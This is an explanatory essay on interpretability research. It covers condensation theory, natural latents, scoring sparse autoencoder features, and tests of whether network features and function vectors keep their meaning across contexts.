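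In the last row, the topic is the right piece of information but has the wrong scope. Its scope no longer includes token 1, so we have to store token 1 whole. Answering a question about tokens 1 and 2 then takes 2 bits for token 1, 1 for the topic and 1 for the choice of word in token 2.

The theory depends on the assumption that people ask questions about several tokens at once. If they only asked about one token at a time, storing each token whole would be perfect, and there would be no reason to have topics. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by the results it leads to, and has the same doubt about the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The theory also ignores the amount of computation required, so it treats a notebook that takes a year to decipher the same as a plain one of the same length.

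### When two filings have to agree

Two people could file the same data differently. Eisenstat's main result is that if both filings are perfect, then for any set $S$ of observations, the latents whose scopes include all of $S$ contain the same information in both. (Some accounts number this Theorem 4.15 and its approximate version 5.8, and others 5.15 and 6.8.)

The proof relies on two properties of perfect filings. Any single observation in a latent's scope determines the latent, and latents depend on each other only through latents with wider scopes. Suppose Alice files the topic under all three tokens and Bob has some other perfect filing. Then:

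1. Token 1 determines Alice's topic. Bob's latents with token 1 in their scope determine token 1, so they also determine the topic.
2. By the same reasoning, so do Bob's latents with token 2 in their scope.
3. These two groups of latents are independent of each other given the latents they have in common. Anything that both groups determine must therefore already be in the common ones, whose scopes include tokens 1 and 2.
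4. Repeating this with token 3 leaves only Bob's latent with all three tokens in its scope, so that latent determines Alice's topic.

The same argument works in the other direction, so Alice and Bob have the same topic variable, whatever they call its values.

For narrower scopes, the theorem covers only the record and the topic taken together. For token 1, Alice could record whether the word is in the set "cat or hammer" or the set "dog or saw", while Bob records whether it is in "cat or saw" or "dog or hammer". Either record takes 1 bit and gives the word once we know the topic, so both filings are perfect, but neither record determines the other. The theorem therefore allows a category like "cat or saw", which is as odd as the diagonals in the table of four passages.

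The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observations and their probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that a perfect filing exists, and the theory has no algorithm for finding one.

Perfect filings are in fact fragile. Suppose we replace both "dog" and "saw" with "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. One token no longer always reveals the topic, so no perfect filing exists. Whether a shared latent is still worthwhile depends on the question. If we start with each token stored whole and add a latent $F$ with scope $S$, the score for a question about $A$ changes by

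$$H(F) - \sum_{i \in A \cap S} I(F; X_i)$$

where $I(F; X_i)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $F$ saves when we record $X_i$. The topic costs 1 bit to read and now saves half a bit per token. It therefore adds 0.5 bits to a question about one token, breaks even on two, and saves 0.5 bits on three.

In a longer text, the topic would soon become clear. After $m$ tokens, the remaining uncertainty about it averages $2^{-m}$ bits, less than a thousandth of a bit after ten tokens. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines "almost perfect condensation" along these lines, requiring only that any sufficiently large part of a latent's scope nearly determines the latent. If the scopes also differ enough, the latents in two such filings should match one to one. Otherwise, a small number of latents in one filing determine each latent in the other.

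This weaker kind of agreement may be more realistic. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, where the latents can be the walker's position at the middle of the whole period, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Two people who cut the periods at different points get different latents, but a few of one person's latents nearly determine each of the other's. A picture of a tree causes a similar problem if a branch is almost as large as the tree, because the scopes are then too similar to separate. Books probably have the same problem, since paragraphs, scenes and chapters overlap in scale. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples than the main one so far, in which each observation is the sum of rolls of several biased dice.

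For some data, every way of storing the information is wasteful. Suppose a lamp on a staircase is on whenever the switches at the two ends are in different positions, and each switch is up half the time. Any two of the three observations determine the third, but one alone gives no information about another. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits, although 2 are enough. Storing them together takes 2 bits, but answering a question about just one of them then means reading both bits.

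### Topics as concepts with a wide scope

In the three-token example, the topic and the choice of word in token 2 are both pieces of information, and one is about three tokens while the other is about one. On this view, topics don't differ in kind from other concepts and just have a wider scope. (The latent here is the choice between animals and tools. In a topic model, "animals" and "tools" would be two topics.)

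The same approach can keep both ways of sorting the four passages. Suppose a novel has two chapters with two passages each. One coin per chapter decides whether it takes place on a ship or in a country house. Another coin decides whether both chapters open with a farewell or a quarrel, and a fourth decides how both end. Filing each coin under the two passages it affects is perfect:

| Latent | Scope |
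|---|---|
| Setting of chapter 1 | Passages 1 and 2 |
| Setting of chapter 2 | Passages 3 and 4 |
| Opening act | Passages 1 and 3 |
| Closing act | Passages 2 and 4 |

If we filed only the settings as shared latents and stored each act within its passage, a question about the two openings would take 4 bits instead of 3. Passages 1 and 4, which lie on a diagonal, share no coin, so no perfect filing has information whose scope is exactly those two passages. By the agreement theorem, any other perfect filing has the same four latents up to relabelling.

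So condensation keeps the rows and columns and excludes the diagonals, without anyone setting weights or listing attributes. But it works this neatly because independent coins generated the data and someone chose to treat passages as the observations. Demski points out that dividing the world into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

Wide scope isn't enough to make something a topic in the everyday sense. A book's language and its author's style have a scope as wide as any subject's, but neither is a topic in that sense.

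Functional concepts can also have a very wide scope. In the algorithmic version of condensation, the observations are one fixed body of data and the latents are strings that a program uses to print it. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (Gillen, 2026) describes a picture of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string represents "red square" and two more represent the individual squares. The shared string then has the pixels of both squares in its scope. Likewise, a string for what farewells have in common would include farewells from thousands of books in its scope, whereas a string for a particular voyage might be about a single chapter.

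(This version has a technical problem. In a long random sequence with 70% ones, each digit contains about 0.88 bits of information, but a string that records one digit can't be shorter than 1 bit. Filing each digit separately therefore gains nothing from knowing about the 70%. Gillen mentions a fix by Eisenstat, in which the shared string supplies probabilities, so that recording a one costs 0.51 bits and a zero 1.74.)

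A stronger reason for a difference in kind is that a role depends on how things relate. "Someone leaves" might make one passage a farewell and another a journey. Condensation can represent this, because a latent can contribute differently to each observation. But the score depends only on scopes and bit counts, so it doesn't distinguish a latent that repeats a subject in two passages from one that gives them complementary roles.

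Roles may also be harder to file well. One page often shows that a chapter takes place at sea, but the clues that a man is a guest may be spread across several pages. A role that can be worked out only by combining passages doesn't fit a perfect filing, as with the lamp and its switches. Almost perfect condensation is still possible if the scope contains many more passages than are needed to work out the role.

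Condensation gives good reason to think that topics are concepts and that Dury's contrast between the two is misplaced. It doesn't show that topical and functional similarity are the same, because concepts with equally wide scopes can still relate observations in these two different ways.

### Natural latents

A closely related theory starts from translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over $X_1, \dots, X_n$ if it meets two conditions:

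- Mediation: the observations are independent given $\Lambda$, so that $P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: every observation on its own determines $\Lambda$, at least approximately, so that $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for every $i$.

The topic of "cat dog cat" meets both conditions exactly. The temperature of a gas in a closed container meets them approximately, because we can estimate it well from any reasonably large part of the gas, and the details of distant parts are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

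The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. With two observations, the mediating latent must determine whatever they have in common. A redundant latent is something they have in common, because each observation determines it. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ determines it. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too, which gives redundancy. Therefore, if both latents satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent.

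The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Both batches usually have the same majority result, unless the bias is close to one half. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

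However, many sets of observations have no natural latent. In the novel with two chapters, passages 1 and 4 share no information, so a latent that each of them determines would have to be constant. A constant can't explain why passages 1 and 2 have the same setting. Passages 1 and 2 alone have a natural latent, the setting of their chapter, and passages 1 and 3 have another.

Condensation can combine several such local latents into one system. A natural latent is the special case in which all the shared information has the same scope. We can turn it into a filing by putting the latent under all the observations and each observation's remaining details under that observation. Conversely, a good filing yields a weaker natural latent over any set of observations, which we can still determine if we leave out any one of them. In the novel, this latent consists of all four coins, and any three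 passages reveal it.

Condensation has to include unshared details in some latent because its latents must determine every observation, whereas natural latents can leave these details out. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and thinks that people can share concepts without there being one universally correct set. But Demski adds that condensation does currently give conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

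### Scoring the features of neural networks

An experiment in April 2026 computed the condensation score for features from neural networks, apparently for the first time. It began with a small language model trained on the three-token data. A linear classifier could identify the topic from the model's activity with perfect accuracy, but that accuracy didn't reveal the topic's scope.

One way to find a feature's scope is to delete the feature and see which predictions get worse. Deleting the topic worsens only the predictions of tokens 2 and 3, because the model predicts token 1 before it has seen any tokens. This gives the wrong scope in the last row of the table. Measuring which tokens have mutual information with the feature gives the right scope, because it shows what the feature is about rather than what the model uses it for.

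The main comparison was between SAEs, random directions and principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The experimenter took vectors that models produced from 50,000 short texts, turned each method's features into yes-or-no variables with a threshold, and used mutual information to assign scopes. The score measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing each token whole.

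| Data | What the tokens share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns in eight tokens | Seven yes-or-no flags, each about two, four or eight tokens | The SAE got 86% of the way to the ideal score, far ahead of the others |
| First eight words of children's stories | Openings such as "once upon a time there was a" | The SAE came first and random directions last, with smaller gaps |
| Five random words, then the first one again | Which of 50 words it was | Principal components clearly beat the SAE |

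The SAE did well on the planted data partly because each flag was true 15% of the time, and an SAE is designed to find patterns present in only a few inputs. The score was best when each feature was active on 15% of texts, which is encouraging because the procedure didn't use the true rate.

The repeated word is a different kind of variable, one choice among 50, which contains $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Each method had four yes-or-no features to represent it. The SAE's features each picked out one word, such as "gym" or "pen", and were active on about 2% of texts. Together, four such features provide

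$$4 \times 0.02 \log_2 50 + 0.92 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.92} \approx 0.56 \text{ bits}$$

The principal components made coarser splits, each active for about 20% of the words. Four splits of that size can provide up to 2.9 bits. With a pool of only 8 words, four single-word features would provide 2 of the 3 bits, and the principal components' lead did shrink when the experimenter reduced the pool. An SAE with 50 features might have done better, but it would have represented one variable with 50 features of the same scope, which is a form of feature splitting.

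The score seems to measure how well a method's assumptions fit the shape of the shared information, so it doesn't show that SAE features are better concepts in general. Missing a rare concept also hardly changes the score, because a flag that is true 0.1% of the time contains only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.61 bits for one that is true 15% of the time. In other planted data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features, the most frequent ones, while explaining 71% of the variance.

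The results on stories also depend on using word positions as the observations. Story openings resemble one another position by position. In random 12-token windows from web pages, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each token whole, presumably because a given position in a random window, such as the third token, has no typical content. Phrases or passages might be better observations, but the number of possible scopes grows from 255 for 8 observations to about $10^{15}$ for 50.

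*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of the features in one large SAE were shared across random seeds. This result doesn't test the agreement theorem, because the theorem applies only to filings that score well and allows two filings to divide the same information differently. A fair test would compare the total information that two high-scoring SAEs contain about each scope, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

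## Recognising the same concept across contexts

Condensation takes the observations and their probabilities as given, so it doesn't have to explain how anyone would recognise that two passages share a piece of information. Someone who finds a feature in a network has to work this out, and may know only that the feature is active on some passages that look like farewells. Whether it stands for farewells depends on how it behaves when the wording, language, format or collection of texts changes.

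### A definition with two error rates

Barez and colleagues require a concept to be identifiable across contexts, in the sense that its meaning stays the same. Recognising it can still depend on context, since a reader may well need the rest of a sentence to tell which kind of bank it is about. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, a set of course notes, describes concepts as invariants, meaning "internal structures whose functional roles remain unchanged under many transformations", such as switching languages and rephrasing prompts. How we would know that we had found a concept is left as a discussion question in the notes.

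Part of an answer is what we can call cross-context identity: a representation stands for a concept only if it responds to the same thing when wording, language, format or dataset changes. To measure this, take inputs $x$ on which the representation is active and change each one into $x'$. Some changes keep the concept, while others remove it and leave as much else as possible alone. If $r$ is 1 when the representation is active and 0 otherwise, there are two ways to fail:

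$$\text{miss rate} = P\big(r(x')=0 \mid r(x)=1,\ \text{the change keeps the concept}\big)$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P\big(r(x')=1 \mid r(x)=1,\ \text{the change removes the concept}\big)$$

Both have to be low, since a feature that is active on every input never misses.

Suppose three features are active on the ship farewell from the four passages. One responds to the sea, one to farewells, and one to both ship farewells and house quarrels, which share neither setting nor event.

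| Change to the ship farewell | Sea feature | Farewell feature | Diagonal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it | Active | Active | Active |
| Translate it into French | Active | Active | Active |
| Move it to a country house | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Turn it into a quarrel | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Change both setting and act | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Paraphrase and translation tests don't distinguish the three features, because a topic detector passes them as easily as a detector of acts. If someone has labelled the sea feature "farewell", exposing the mistake takes a farewell about something else, or a text about the sea that isn't a farewell. The feature itself isn't defective, because it has cross-context identity for "at sea", just not for "farewell". The test therefore only makes sense once someone has said what the feature is supposed to stand for.

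### One direction in four collections of text

Switching to another dataset is a crude test, because it changes almost everything at once. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the language model BERT. One dataset contained questions from the website Quora, two came from Wikipedia and one came from online novels. BERT turned each sentence into 768 numbers, called neurons, and the researchers looked at which sentences had the highest values for a given neuron.

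For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, people took things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looks like a concept, but none of the three labels would let anyone predict the other two lists. (The neuron may track something that all three have in common, but it's hard to say what.)

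Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, so finding a pattern in a direction's list doesn't show that the direction is special.

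Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. The top sentences for a direction come from the edge of the region, where they tend to be close together and therefore alike. A list of top sentences may therefore depend on what lies at the edge of that dataset's region, which differs between datasets.

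They distinguish global concepts, whose direction means the same thing everywhere, from dataset-level concepts, whose direction has meaning only within one dataset. Local concepts form clusters but have no direction. To look for global concepts, they tested whether each of 915 words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four datasets, and about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. If the datasets were independent, the single-dataset rates imply that the latter figure would be about 0.06%. Global directions therefore seem to exist, but they are rare. The words with the most shared trends included "can", "is" and "was", which suggests that these directions reflect grammar more than subject matter.

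This is a reason to be careful with labels from one library. Dury's test on five unseen novels was a mild change of context, since they were still novels.

### Words with several senses

A more controlled test keeps the word and changes its meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, as with "space" for a gap between teeth and for a clearing in the jungle. In the other half the senses differ, as with the gap between teeth and outer space. The researchers checked whether the SAE feature with the highest activation on the word was the same in both sentences. These are their results for three publicly available SAEs:

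| Model the SAE was trained on | Same top feature when the sense is the same | Same top feature when the senses differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature hardly depended on the word's sense, so it seems to have followed the word itself or something else about the sentences. An SAE that activated features at random would also get 50%, because two sentences would almost never have the same top feature. It would therefore have almost no false alarms but miss nearly every pair that shares a sense.

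The sense may still be present in features other than the top one, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature sometimes reflects something unrelated to the word's meaning. In their own SAEs, trained on GPT-2, features separated the senses better from about the sixth layer onwards. This is unsurprising, because the network has to combine a word with its surroundings before it can represent which sense is meant.

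A feature that only detects topics could also pass this test. The two senses of "space" belong to different subjects, so a feature for astronomy would separate them.

### Changing everything except the meaning

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tests for the opposite error by keeping the meaning and changing the form. Serbian suits this test because it is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's texts and travel guides, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases checked by native speakers. For each text, Karne recorded which SAE features of Gemma-3-27B were active at the last token, then measured the overlap between pairs of texts as the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

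| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The SAEs typically had between 10 and 20 active features. If each text activates 15, an overlap of 0.39 means two texts share about 8 features, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share 3 or 4. Some features therefore seem to track content even when the form changes completely. But the unrelated sentences in the last row differ in everything, including subject, so topic features alone could account for the difference in overlap. Pairs with the same subject but different roles would be a harder baseline.

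Karne then looked at individual features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatically written labels described content. The miss rates on other versions of the same sentences were:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
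| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except the Serbian Cyrillic one, an exception no one would expect from the label.

The gap between Serbian and the other languages is partly due to selection, as Karne notes, because every feature had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian. The gap between the two alphabets is more likely due to training data, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and most Serbian text uses the Latin alphabet. Selection can't explain this second gap, because Karne used neither alphabet to choose the features.

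*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) sets a similar standard, that a feature should "remain available when the input meaning is preserved", and also tests it with paraphrases. When one feature fails to activate, the network may still represent the concept, because another feature may have activated instead. For example, a feature for telegram farewells can activate on some farewells in place of the farewell feature.

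### The same relation with new subjects

Experiments on tasks come closer to testing a role, because they change the subject too. A prompt might list "hot → cold" and "big → small" and end with "clean →", so that the model has to work out that it should give the opposite. The pairs have no subject in common, so a representation of "opposite" has to stay the same across them. Experimenters can also keep the word and change the relation, by asking for the French translation of "clean" instead.

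Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. ("Function" here means a mapping from inputs to outputs, not what a passage does in a story.) Their procedure was:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and record the average output of each head.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which leave no relation to work out.
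3. During these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Take the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

Given a word with no examples, the model GPT-J did the intended task 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In 20 other prompt layouts, it raised accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", adding the vector raised the rate at which the model produced the opposite from 0.3% to 67.7%.

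Todd and colleagues took a function vector from a task in one format and showed that it has an effect in other formats. They conclude that function vectors are robust to changes in context, but this result doesn't show that the model produces the same vector when it encounters the task in another format.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether language models represent the same concept in the same way when the prompt format changes. They used seven relations, including opposites, causes and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They extracted vectors from four models, using 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format. The function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice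 prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, largely regardless of the relation.

A simple model fits both results. Suppose every function vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part $c$ for the relation and a part $f$ for the format, with all the different parts at right angles. Then

$$\cos(\text{same format, different relation}) = |f|^2 \qquad \cos(\text{same relation, different format}) = |c|^2 = 1 - |f|^2$$

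If the first cosine is 0.90, the second is 0.10, which corresponds to nearly a right angle. The same trade-off applies to "wood" and "mason" as neighbours of "carpenter". The function vector contains some information about the relation, but the format accounts for most of the vector.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. The five best heads for function vectors and the five best for concept vectors didn't overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 had at most four in common. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice formats, so they aren't perfectly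 invariant either.

To compare what the vectors do, the researchers wrote prompts with three pairs for one relation, such as opposites, followed by two translations into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally begins the French translation, with a probability of 49%, while "sweet" has only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when they added a vector for opposites:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
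|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

This single example fits the overall pattern, in which function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

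Here the function vector drives behaviour, but the concept vector is the one that stays the same across contexts. This is awkward for any definition that requires a concept to do both. The concept vector is the better candidate for "opposite" if a concept must stay the same across contexts. The function vector represents something more like "opposite, in multiple-choice format". Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set of heads may detect the relation while the other carries it out, or that the invariant heads may just be a backup. Lovering and Pavlick found a similar gap in image networks between what a classifier could read and what the predictions relied on. I would therefore not take evidence that a representation is invariant as evidence that it affects behaviour, or the reverse.

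A representation of meaning can, however, be largely independent of language and also determine the output, as in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) use "concept" for the meaning of a word or name. They had Llama-2-7b translate a word from Japanese into Chinese, and replaced the outputs of 80 "concept induction heads" with those from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian. The model tended to write "child" in Chinese. This changed the meaning but kept the language, much like changing the act of a passage while keeping its setting. When they instead took the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt and put them into a German-to-Russian one, the model tended to keep the word's meaning but answer in English.

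Other results from 2026 suggest that models represent a task in several ways, each of which works over a different range of contexts. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that a vector for translating from English into one language also raises the rank of correct words in other languages. Because the heads in Feucht and colleagues' experiment carried a particular output language, function vectors probably contain both a general signal for translation and a more specific one. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors shared across languages improved emotion detection but didn't fully replace examples in the prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompting styles share a set of components distinct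 from the function-vector heads.

### How much variation is enough

Todd and colleagues tried 20 prompt layouts with different prefixes and separators, and function vectors mostly kept working. Switching to multiple choice revealed more than all 20 layouts together. The number of variations therefore matters less than whether each one separates the concept from some other explanation. A feature that seems to represent farewells might instead respond to, for example, the word "goodbye", sadness, dialogue or harbours. Useful tests would include farewells without the word, cheerful farewells, silent farewells and farewells far from any harbour, along with sad scenes at harbours where nobody leaves.

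The number of examples of each kind of change matters. If a feature misses none of $n$ randomly chosen examples, the highest miss rate $p$ compatible with this at the 95% confidence level satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This rate is about 1% for 300 examples but 26% for ten, and people often label features after reading about ten.

Requiring no errors would be too strict, since the lowest overall miss rate for English paraphrases at any layer in Karne's experiment was 7.3%. It seems better to report the error rates together with the range of contexts they apply to, such as English fiction. However, any label can look accurate if the range is narrow enough. Neuron 221 may well stand for "questions about songs" on Quora, but the contexts there hardly vary, so we can't learn much from the label about new cases. A range like "everything except Serbian Cyrillic" is broad, but it just describes where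 the feature fails.

### Whether human concepts would pass

An English reader who doesn't know the Cyrillic alphabet could have the concept of an Olympic athlete and still miss it in every one of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, because they can't read them. The same might be true of a network, so a miss counts against a feature only if the network understood the text. One could check this by prompting Gemma to translate the sentences that its features missed. If the translations are correct, the model's concept must involve more than the feature.

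Human concepts also change with context in ways that have nothing to do with reading. Someone might count "see you tomorrow" as a farewell when discussing politeness but not when discussing partings in novels. In research that Machery reviews, many participants accepted both that tomatoes are a fruit and that they aren't. People also group animals by kind or by habitat, depending on what they want to know. If a concept had to avoid all such shifts to count as the same across contexts, people would have very few concepts.

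Concepts also vary between people. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) proposes ways to study this and examines whether people's representations of climate concepts vary with latitude, and those of political and economic concepts with age. It also compares ways of eliciting concepts, such as definitions, which let people express how a concept's properties are related, and single-word associations, which are available for thousands of words. A person's concept of a farewell might therefore look different depending on the format of the question, the same difficulty that function vectors raise.

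The requirement becomes more reasonable if we keep the question fixed. Moving a scene from a ship to a house doesn't change whether somebody in it is saying goodbye for good, so the answer shouldn't change. If we ask about partings instead of politeness, we are asking a different question, and a different answer isn't a mistake. People would probably pass this version most of the time, but not always, because whether a change keeps the meaning is a matter of judgment. The native speakers in Karne's study accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without corrections but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and they may have rejected some just because they sounded unnatural. A fair standard for a farewell feature would be the miss rate of readers who label the same passages before and after each change.

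## Whether a discovered concept must match a human one

When researchers rely on readers to judge a feature, they assume it stands for something readers would recognise. But an unsupervised method could also find a pattern that recurs across contexts and supports predictions, but that nobody has a word for. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a pattern a concept, and the usual ways of scoring discovered concepts mostly don't count it as one.

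### Concepts with and without human names

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define concepts as human-understandable descriptions of what a model has learned to represent. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, loosely define a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful". They treat clusters of BERT's vectors as candidates and accept one as a concept only if people can say what its words have in common. They think BERT may also learn relations that people can't comprehend, but they call clusters based on those relations uninterpretable.

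*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the opposite premise, that machines have some concepts that people lack. Barez and colleagues also hold that people can understand only some concepts, writing that concepts "need not admit a natural human description".

In 2023, for example, researchers extracted new concepts that had no human name from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. However, the researchers looked for concepts that were teachable, so we can't infer from their success what share of a machine's concepts people could learn.

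A pattern with "no human name" may still have a short description, as doomscrolling did before someone coined the term. It may instead need a page of description, or people may be able to learn it only from examples, or not at all. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but object that long descriptions are hard to use and to combine with other words. If every concept does have a description, part of their disagreement with Dalvi and colleagues is only about vocabulary, because an annotator could write a long label.

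Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand whatever algorithms allow a network to generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true. They may be right, but the field's dependence on the principle isn't evidence for it.

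### Saying that a network learned "airplane"

Researchers who trained an image network to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars reported that it had learned the concept "airplane" in the process. Their method, network dissection, finds the image regions that activate a neuron most and compares them with regions that a separate program has labelled. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this conclusion already depends on human interpretation, which can go wrong in two ways:

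- The labelling program has a fixed list of concepts. "Airplane" may be the best match on the list and still be wrong, because the right concept may not be on it. Philosophers call this the bad-lot argument.
- People who look at the regions themselves don't need a list, but one region fits several descriptions. Where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference.

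Further tests can rule out some descriptions. A shiny-tube detector should respond to a metal pipe with slats and ignore a canvas biplane. Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, and using artificial images in which the parts of objects have known labels. Some descriptions may agree in every case anyone could test, but then they make the same predictions, so for most purposes the choice between them matters little.

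The argument shows that naming a concept requires interpretation, but not that having one does. The neuron responds to the same images whether or not anybody looks at them. Räz says that content people can't comprehend doesn't correspond to a concept, but this fits poorly with the theory in the same article, which ties concepts to abilities. A network's ability to sort images and represent which features go together doesn't depend on whether an observer can understand it.

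In practice, Räz and Hewitt et al. would probably give similar advice about labels. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt et al. would call what it represents $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. A human label is a hypothesis about a unit, which is easy to forget once the label is in use.

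### Overlap with labelled categories

Dalvi and colleagues took BERT's vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences in news articles and grouped them into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. The annotators' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A topic cluster easily passes this test. Dalvi and colleagues give a group of ice-hockey team names as one example of a concept, and 152 of their annotators' 174 labels concern meaning, including many subjects such as sports and entertainment. There is also no null baseline for the 87.1%. In the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, so a high rate of readable groups may be weak evidence of what BERT has learned.

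Dalvi and colleagues instead used an automatic rule for all 1,000 clusters. A cluster matches a category if at least 90% of its tokens have that category's label.

| Type of label | Clusters that match a category |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| WordNet | 39 |

The rule requires a cluster to lie almost entirely inside a category, but not to cover much of it. Two clusters of decimal numbers, one of percentages and one of sums of money, both matched "cardinal number". A cluster of hockey players' names would presumably match "proper noun" and "capitalised", so a topic cluster can pass for reasons unrelated to its topic.

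When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser categories than the standard ones. But merging categories can't lower the number of matches, since a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns.

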